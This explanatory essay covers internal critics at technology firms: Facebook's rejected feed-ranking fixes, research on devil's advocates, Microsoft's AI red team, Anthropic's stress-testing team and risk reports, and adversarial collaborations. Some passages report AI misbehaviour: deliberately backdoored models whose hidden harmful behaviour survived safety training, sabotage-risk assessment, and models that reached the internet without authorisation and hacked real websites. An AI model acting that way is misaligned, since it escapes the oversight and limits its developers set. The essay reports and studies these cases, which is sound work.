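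The change did what the business needed. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and more people used the site each day. Its effect on users' experience is less clear. In surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a leaked 2018 test in which the new ranking slightly increased the number of people who were highly satisfied. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being.

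Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 percent negative. Both had possible motives for blaming the algorithm, since Peretti had lost traffic and the party might have wanted an excuse for its own attacks. However, Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India, and their own data showed that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

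### One fix, from proposal to decision

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the algorithm that moved a post up a user's feed based on the discussion, including arguments, predicted to follow if that user shared it. The fix was to stop giving posts credit for this predicted discussion, which didn't require anyone to judge whether a post was true.

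In early tests on civic and health posts, the fix reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other topics. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues that April. He was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was also making changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, but most posts on other topics kept the boost.

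The restriction to certain topics mattered because software had to decide which posts were civic. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan for a later test, staff wrote that the software missed many civic posts in countries at risk of violence. They wanted to remove the boost from all posts in those countries for a small group of users and observe the effects for a month.

Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for the engagement Facebook would have lost through the wider fix that Zuckerberg refused. A related experiment suggests that short tests can exaggerate such losses. Facebook left a random group of users with fewer of the ranking rules that favoured quality. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month, these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts than everyone else, and most measures of their activity were higher. After two years, they were less active than everyone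 else. Companies typically run launch tests for only a week or two, so an executive could easily reject a fix that would eventually have made up the lost engagement. However, the rules that made the most difference dealt with clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, and removing downstream MSI might not have had the same benefit.

In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predictions of whether people would comment on or share political posts. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes a later internal document showing that Facebook stopped using those predictions to rank civic posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive topics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said a ranking change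 was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades.

### Other advice, accepted and rejected

Merrill and Oremus describe a long argument over angry reactions. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes three other proposals.

| Proposal | What staff found or expected | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stop counting angry reactions in a post's favour | Posts that drew them were more likely to contain misinformation | Rejected more than once in 2019, adopted in September 2020 |
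| Demote posts that users would probably call "bad for the world" | Less objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often | Approved in a weaker form that did not reduce visits |
| Tell users when they had interacted with false news | More notifications for people who shared false news from right-wing sites | Kept for Covid-19 only |
| Demote posts that attract floods of hateful comments | A disproportionate effect on right-wing publishers if applied to pages | Allowed in groups only |

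When Facebook made an angry reaction worth five likes in 2017, an employee warned that favouring controversial posts might help spam and clickbait. After the company cut the value to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. Facebook adjusted other signals at the same time, so the change to angry reactions may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the company seems to have gained little by waiting three years.

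Executives responsible for relations with politicians could also block a change. In a leaked memo, a Facebook employee wrote that the Communications and Public Policy teams often blocked changes they thought could harm powerful political actors. Guy Rosen, who ran integrity, denied that politics or lost usage had stopped the notifications or the wider demotion of hateful discussions. He said that the notifications had not worked as well as hoped, and that the demotion would have let people hurt a page by filling it with abuse. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, said the company never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. A large part of the complaint from employees who had talked to the newspaper was that they could not make decisions, and Osborne also said that they had no authority to do so.

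### The 2020 election and the end of Civic Integrity

Facebook had spent months preparing "break glass" measures for a disputed election. A few days after the vote in November 2020, staff showed Zuckerberg that false claims of fraud were spreading fast. He agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. This made CNN and NPR more visible and highly partisan pages, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, less visible. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed". Rosen said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

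*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) compared how posts with at least 100 reshares spread before and during the emergency measures. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false averaged 770 reshares before 9 October and 495 over the next two months, a 36 percent drop. The average for all posts fell 2 percent. When Facebook relaxed the measures in December, the average for false posts rose to 572.

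Although the timing suggests that the measures worked, the number of widely shared false posts had been falling since July, well before most of the measures began. Meta, as the company has been called since 2021, refused the academics' request for more details. Facebook also failed to carry out at least one measure fully. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) found 12 political groups among the 100 that Facebook most often recommended to a panel of 1,900 users in December 2020.

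In early December, Facebook broke up Civic Integrity and moved its roughly 300 people into a larger organisation under Rosen, according to Alex Heath of The Information. The company told TIME (2021) that this would spread the team's experience. Microsoft later gave a similar reason for closing its Ethics and Society team. Five weeks after the break-up, rioters attacked the US Capitol, and Facebook hurriedly restored some of its emergency measures. A former team member told TIME that the break-up had made it harder to respond. That is one person's judgement, and Facebook had also withdrawn several measures before the attack, so the effect of the reorganisation is difficult to isolate.

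Facebook lost goodwill when it dissolved its Civic Integrity team after the 2020 election. Haugen told Congress that the move felt like a betrayal of people who had sacrificed a great deal to protect the election, and she left in 2021. By 2022, about 60 people worked mainly on elections, while others divided their time between elections and other projects, according to a New York Times report excerpted on Election Law Blog.

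### Would the rejected fixes have helped users?

Facebook's own tests are fairly good evidence that its staff knew how to reduce how much misinformation people saw. It is harder to show that this would have changed what people believed. Meta and a group of academics studied that question during the 2020 campaign by altering the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for three months.

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Science, 2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but did not become detectably less polarised. They also knew less about the news. Withdrawing the downstream boost, the fix that was rejected, is a milder change than removing all reshares, so it would probably have done little to change an individual American's opinions in three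 months. A companion experiment in Nature, which Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* also covers, found that posts from like-minded sources were common but not polarising.

Another Science experiment gave people a chronological feed. They spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and saw a 70 percent larger share of untrustworthy content, again with no detectable change in polarisation. Social Media Today reports that Facebook had already nearly switched off ranking for 0.05 percent of users in 2018, and those users hid 50 percent more posts. Haugen had recommended chronological feeds, but Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* notes that the leaked papers never mention one as a reasonable alternative. We can therefore learn little from the Science experiment about the fixes that integrity staff proposed.

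The comparison group, which used the ordinary feed, was also unusual. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook introduced 63 emergency changes during the chronological-feed experiment. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views in the ordinary feed fell by about 24 percent around that time. The ordinary algorithm may therefore have looked better in the experiment than it usually was.

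A more basic limitation is that these experiments changed what some readers saw but not publishers' incentives. Peretti complained that the 2018 algorithm rewarded divisive posts and so encouraged people to produce them. BuzzFeed would not change its output for a few thousand volunteers with different feeds, but it might have done so if Facebook had removed the boost for everybody. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about publishers. The experiments also took place in the United States, whereas some integrity staff were trying to prevent violence in countries such as Ethiopia and Sri Lanka. These staff found that demoting deep reshares reduced inflammatory content, but this does not show that it prevented attacks.

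Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the 2023 studies as evidence that the company's platforms did little to polarise people. Talia Stroud, one of the lead academics, told reporters that this was "not the statement we would make", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*.

A newer experiment from the same project comes closer to testing the work of integrity staff. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes how researchers removed posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70 percent, yet none of ten outcomes changed, including belief in false claims. For most people, the change affected only about three of the 250 posts they viewed on Facebook each day. Among the most exposed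 2.5 percent of users, such sources supplied most of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. These users might have benefited more, but the estimates for heavy consumers are less precise.

Some fixes could also backfire. In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board chose to demote posts on sensitive topics as much as possible. The Wall Street Journal reported that views of high-quality publishers fell more than views of outlets users trusted less, and that complaints about misinformation rose. Zuckerberg ended the plan by June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. The plan was much blunter than the one Stepanov had proposed, so its failure is weak evidence against hers.

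### Meta's retreat in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Meta said it would start treating civic posts from people and pages that users follow more like any other post, as Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* reports. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40 American news organisations on Facebook. Reactions to their posts fell 78 percent between 2021 and 2024, and especially sharply for low-quality sources. After the January change, reactions rose again, most of all for low-quality sources. The data end in mid-February 2025, so they cover only the first few weeks after the change.

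That April, Meta replaced its outside fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write corrections. The notes reduce resharing but typically appear after a post has gone viral. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board judged them an inadequate substitute. The researchers who removed repeat offenders' posts in 2020 had relied on fact-checkers' verdicts to identify the offenders, and say the same intervention "is no longer possible" in the United States.

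## Internal red teams and experiments on appointed dissent

Facebook's integrity staff argued for changes because they had concluded from their own data that the changes were needed. Members of an internal red team argue partly because they were assigned to, and their colleagues know it. A developer can therefore dismiss a red team's objection as a performance more easily than a worried colleague's objection. Researchers have studied whether this matters by comparing sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against whatever the group prefers.

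### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is usually better than no critic at all. A 1990 meta-analysis by the management researcher Charles Schwenk found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe the usual alternative as an "expert-based" approach without conflict, in which people receive a recommendation and nobody is assigned to criticise it. This is a weak baseline, so the finding suggests that organised criticism helps a group that would otherwise hear none. A company that already employs a few doubters might do better to listen to them than to appoint a devil's advocate.

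Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read arguments that the researchers had prepared but presented as other people's. On the first ballot, participants learned that two of the others shared their preference for a low award. In some versions, a third person, B, argued for a high award. B made the same arguments each time, but some participants thought B was sincere and others thought the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them and separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

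Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, say that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. Their own experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates, one whose real opinion was unknown to participants, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three, measured by the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed.

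Even a devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position did less good than someone who disagreed without being asked. If the same is true in companies, hiring people who share the worries they are paid to raise would not fully solve a red team's problem. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

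Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied what groups chose to read before making a decision. They put 201 employees and managers into 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group favoured articles that supported its preferred option. For example, a group that leaned towards an investment and asked for six encouraging articles and two discouraging ones would show a strong bias.

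Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because people who all agreed felt more confident and saw less need to look for problems. But the groups differed in more than the sincerity of the dissent. In a group with a real dissenter, only two of the three people favour the leading option, while in a unanimous group with a devil's advocate, all three still do. Nemeth avoided this problem by using identical arguments, but measured thoughts and proposed solutions, which are a step further from an actual decision.

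A later experiment, reported in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), measured whether groups got the answer right. The researchers asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had only some of the information, and the group had to combine it to identify the best candidate. Groups that began by agreeing on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with a disagreement succeeded more often, even when no member had started with the right candidate. A dissenter can therefore be useful even when wrong, because the argument brings out facts that would otherwise go unmentioned.

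These results explain how appointed dissent can improve a decision and still do less than sincere dissent. A devil's advocate raises objections, but colleagues don't have to wonder why an intelligent person disagrees with them. They may also feel that they have considered the other side and can stop worrying.

The experiments may understate the value of red teams, though. Their participants met briefly and had no careers to protect. At a company, a sincere dissenter may find speaking up too risky, and an official job as a critic gives that person permission. A red team can also run tests. An engineer can dismiss an argument by saying that the critic is only playing a role, but this is a poor answer to a test that shows the product failing. The experimental results probably apply best when a red team is criticising somebody's reasoning and has little new evidence.

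### Microsoft's AI red team

Microsoft's AI red team mostly produces demonstrations. The company set up the team in 2018 to focus mainly on security, and later had it test for harmful content too. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a January 2025 paper by Bullwinkel, Minnich and other team members, describes more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including AI models and the assistants and features Microsoft built on them.

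Some of the team's findings had an obvious remedy, such as a security hole in a video-processing application caused by an outdated software component, which developers could replace. The team also examined how a chatbot responded to a user in distress, and whether an image generator relied on gender stereotypes when someone asked for a picture of a boss and a secretary. A software update can't determine what a good answer to a distressed person is, and Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that this part of the work needs human judgement and knowledge of different cultures.

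The clearest way to turn a red team's findings into changes is a "break-fix" cycle, in which the red team finds failures, developers change the system, and the red team tests it again. Microsoft used several rounds of this on its Phi-3 language models. Retesting checks whether the repair worked, which addresses a complaint from ethics staff at other companies. The cycle requires the red team to start while the developers can still retrain the model.

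Microsoft might have learned of many of these faults anyway from customers or outside security researchers. Finding them before release is still useful, because a flaw that a colleague reports early harms fewer people than one that a criminal discovers later. The paper is the team's account of its own work, written to teach other testers, and it gives no count of the launches that the team delayed or stopped. It is good evidence that the team notices faults and that developers fix some of them, but little evidence about what happens when the team and a product manager disagree about whether to launch.

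### A team assigned to doubt the safety case

Evan Hubinger started the Alignment Stress-Testing team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with two colleagues in January 2024. The team's job was to look for ways in which Anthropic's alignment methods, which are meant to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, could fail. Other staff would run the tests that the company's safety policy required. Hubinger's team would assess whether those tests and the company's commitments were good enough, and if the company's plans would not work, try to demonstrate that.

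The team soon gained a formal role in release decisions. In October 2024, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Hubinger (2024) explained in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that the new version required internal feedback on the company's reports about what a model could do and what safeguards it needed, and that his team was responsible for this review. He called it a "second line of defense", after the people who test the models and build the safeguards.

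The team also does research, which is more persuasive than opinion. It deliberately creates badly behaved models in a laboratory to study them. In one project, it gave models hidden harmful behaviour and found that ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Hubinger thought such models could be used to test Anthropic's argument that advanced AI is safe if the company develops a convincing one, and to show other people why a pause or some other drastic step might be necessary if it does not.

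The team's first substantial public review came in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the internal review, and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, wrote an external one. Both sets of reviewers agreed with the rating but doubted some of the report's arguments and evidence.

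According to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Ziegler and Hubinger's stress-testing team could see all the information available to the people who wrote the report. The team checked the report's facts, independently analysed many of the results and wrote, in effect, a critique. It had less influence over timing. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and the report took about six months, so the review came out long after customers had started using the model. The report was a rehearsal, and Anthropic's policy did not yet require one.

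Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with the two review teams led them to revise their account of the dangers substantially. The exercise also supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models, intended to make their written reasoning reflect what they are doing more reliably. It is hard to say how many of these changes Anthropic owed to its internal critics, because METR was asking questions at the same time and writing the report was revealing in itself. Bowman mentions a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the nine routes to disaster they considered. He credits the discovery to the exercise as a whole.

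The reviewers' agreement with the rating is also weaker evidence than it looks. The authors revised the report several times with both review teams, so they could have removed whatever the reviewers found most objectionable. Readers see only the disagreements that remained. To judge how much the reviewers changed the report, readers would need the first draft and the reviewers' comments on it.

METR, an outside organization, received an unredacted draft of the internal review (METR, 2025) and a draft of the stress-testing team's review of the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). If an executive had persuaded the team to tone down a review between draft and publication, METR could have noticed. Sharing drafts with an outsider is an easy protection against capture that few of the ethics teams at other companies had.

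### Who decides after the review

Anthropic automatically passes advice from its internal critics to senior decision-makers. Under a 2026 version of its scaling policy, specialists draft a risk report and the company collects internal comments on the report's methods and gaps. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed.

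The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, also receive the internal comments, so a manager cannot simply hide a critical review. But the board and the Trust normally receive the comments after the two executives have approved the report. They must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

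The scaling officer both approves releases and receives reports that the company has broken its policy, so an employee who thought a release had broken the rules might have to complain to the person who approved it. Anthropic (2026) lists a change in March that gave employees more channels for reporting such concerns, which should help.

A reviewer also has fewer fixed rules to appeal to since Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the employee who led the rewrite, says the earlier versions made it easy to think the company was committing to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. The essay argues that the new version is more honest and removes requirements that had distorted safety work. That may be right, but it is much easier to tell a chief executive that a model has crossed an agreed line than to say it seems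 too risky.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The most expensive decision that followed internal findings at Anthropic did not depend on a rule. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only.

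Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document that describes the model and its tests, reports that early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, in case it damaged internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. Tests then showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that these abilities would help attackers as well as defenders, and chose to give defenders a head start.

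The card reports tests of these abilities by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tries to find out everything the company's models can do. Internal testers produced evidence, and the company gave up, at least for a while, the revenue from selling its best model to everyone. That is a bigger sacrifice than any that the ethics staff at Google, Microsoft or the other companies described. The card also states that Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the decision.

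But it is unclear how much a skeptic influenced the decision to restrict the release. The Frontier Red Team was measuring an ability, and nothing in the card suggests that it had to persuade people who wanted a general release. A leap this large might have been obvious to any security engineer who used the model for a week. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model. The decision may also have suited Anthropic because it supported the company's reputation for caution, drew attention to how capable the model was, and required less computing power than a general release.

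No public record shows that the company planned a general release and then dropped it because of the red team's results. The tests probably mattered, because the company would have had little reason to restrict the model if it had been poor at hacking. It is much less certain that an embedded team had to run them.

Later evidence suggests that the testers were right about at least part of the danger. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding them in practice. That same month Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore delayed public access to this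 level of ability by about two months while the company prepared safeguards.

The 24-hour review was less successful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff were using it under company monitoring. The review was well timed, since it came before the decision, but a day was too short to test how the model would behave in long tasks on a network.

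In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and says that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It rates the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The stress-testing team could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic said it would ask the team whether removing them was appropriate.

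### Repairing a product and refusing to ship it

Microsoft's red team and Anthropic's stress-testing team are both internal critics, but they can fail in different ways because they examine different things.

| | Microsoft's AI red team | Anthropic's stress-testing team |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A product or model | The company's reasons for thinking a model is safe enough |
| Typical finding | A specific failure | A weak argument or missing evidence |
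| Usual response | Developers repair the fault, and the team tests again | The authors revise the report, or the company changes its practices |
| Most unwelcome finding | A fault that nobody can repair before the launch | The company's safety methods do not work |

The red team's job is closer to a hospital pharmacist's, since a developer who fixes a security hole can still launch the product. But a long list of fixed faults may give the false impression that somebody has considered whether the product should exist. A red team could spend a month making a chatbot for lonely teenagers harder to misuse without ever having the chance to say that the company should not sell one.

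The stress-testing team has explicit permission to reach the more drastic conclusion, but its ability to do so in practice hasn't been tested in public, because the team agreed in its published 2025 review that the risk was low. The risk may really have been low, as METR also thought. But Ziegler and Hubinger's livelihoods depended on the company under review. Anthropic's own policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or share a home with someone who works there, and no employee could meet that standard.

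A decision not to release a model also doesn't necessarily mean that the critics have won. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unnamed "Model 2" that was more capable than its best released model. The company kept it for internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the model may have been too dangerous or too specialised to release, or that the company may have worried about helping competitors move faster. Staff were using the model in the meantime, so a critic worried about harm inside the company would have had to object long before the release decision.

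The same risk report shows that internal reviewers can miss a problem even with full access. Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off on platforms where contractors rated its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February report. It thought the gap was very unlikely to have done any harm, but raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. It also said that other unknown problems of this kind now seemed more likely.

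Reviewers who start from the authors' information can test every argument in a report and still miss what the authors missed. Mowshowitz gives another example, in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the risk reports but came to value them because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things it could have kept quiet. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, also thinks the reports make the company more transparent, though they still rely largely on what it says about itself. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, but it did not request one for the August report.

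## Adversarial collaboration between skeptics and proponents

Anthropic's stress-testing team mostly reviews a case that someone else has written. In an adversarial collaboration, the skeptic helps choose the test before anyone knows the result. Scientists developed the method for disputes between rival theories, which otherwise tend to produce years of critical articles and replies. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote an early protocol. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman revised it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), after trying it on one of Kahneman's own disputes. They called the method new, but the journal's *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already done something similar.

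### Kahneman's procedure

The revised protocol works roughly as follows.

1. Instead of publishing a critique, a skeptic proposes joint research to the other side. If the disagreement is deep, they ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter.
2. The two sides design a test together. Each says which results would change its mind, at least to some extent, and how it would interpret a result it does not expect. The arbiter records the answers so that nobody can misremember them later.
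3. The arbiter runs the test and keeps control of the data.
4. Everyone accepts in advance that the first test will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the results.
5. They publish a single article. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, to a length agreed beforehand. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other.

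Kahneman's dispute with Ralph Hertwig concerned a fictional woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers tend to give a lower number than people asked how many are "bank tellers and feminists". This looks like a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a stereotype. Hertwig thought some of them took the phrase to mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, which would make a higher number correct. He predicted that the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, gave each wording to a different group of students.

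| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one other category to judge | Experiment 2: no other category | Experiment 3: five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Experiment 1 supported Kahneman, since the clearer wording made no difference. Hertwig then proposed dropping the extra question about high school teachers, and with his wording the effect vanished. Kahneman, who had not expected this, proposed adding several categories, and the effect came back.

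Hertwig and Kahneman could each have claimed victory by running only the experiment that suited him. Together they found that the extra categories mattered, which neither had predicted. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the conjunction effect, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes overcome the stereotype, but they still disagreed about why. Later evidence tends to support Kahneman. A 2021 replication, summarised in FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, found the effect again in the Linda problem and no support for the ambiguity explanation.

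### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate study applied the method on a much larger scale. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared two theories of how the brain produces experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how much a network's parts influence one another as a single whole. Its proponents expect the network that matters to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex.

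Leading proponents of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed on what would count as passing or failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, published the plan two years before the results appeared in Nature. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Scanners recorded the brain activity of most of them, and electrodes inside the skull recorded that of 34 patients with epilepsy.

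| What the researchers tested | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person sees | The back of the cortex, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | The prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas revealed the type of image, but the prefrontal cortex revealed little about which way a face was turned |
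| How activity continues while an image stays on screen | Steadily, at the back | In prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | Steady activity at the back for the type of image but not its orientation, and no clear prefrontal burst when the image disappeared |
| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | Neither pattern on the agreed measure, though an exploratory measure favoured workspace theory |

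The missing burst was the most serious failure for workspace theory. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain it, because the same methods detected strong prefrontal responses when images appeared. For integrated information theory, the most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony. Its proponents replied that the results still supported their main claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They suggested that the electrodes had missed the synchrony, since only 12 were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues accept that this is possible. Workspace proponents also published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*.

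The neutral researchers declined to give a verdict. They had tested where in the brain each theory expects consciousness to arise, because the mathematical or computational ideas at the centre of the theories are hard to test directly. A theorist could therefore change the location and keep the rest of the theory. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a different adversarial collaboration, describes the related difficulty that a test for which every theory can make a prediction may concern something peripheral to all of them. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out further tests of those two theories in monkeys and mice.

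### Skeptics and worried experts on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on a question that nobody can test directly, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In an earlier tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) had asked specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, to persuade each other. After four months, neither group had changed the other's views much.

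*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 2024 follow-up by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people worried about AI. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and explained their reasoning well. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, helped find them.

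Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. On each call they had to summarise the other person's view, then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
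| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60 percent of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of AI better than humans at over 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

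Six people in the worried group lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The debate itself therefore seems to have changed estimates even less than the table suggests. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the small effect, since the groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

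Skeptics and worried participants disagreed about how quickly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed more generally about evidence. Skeptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species.

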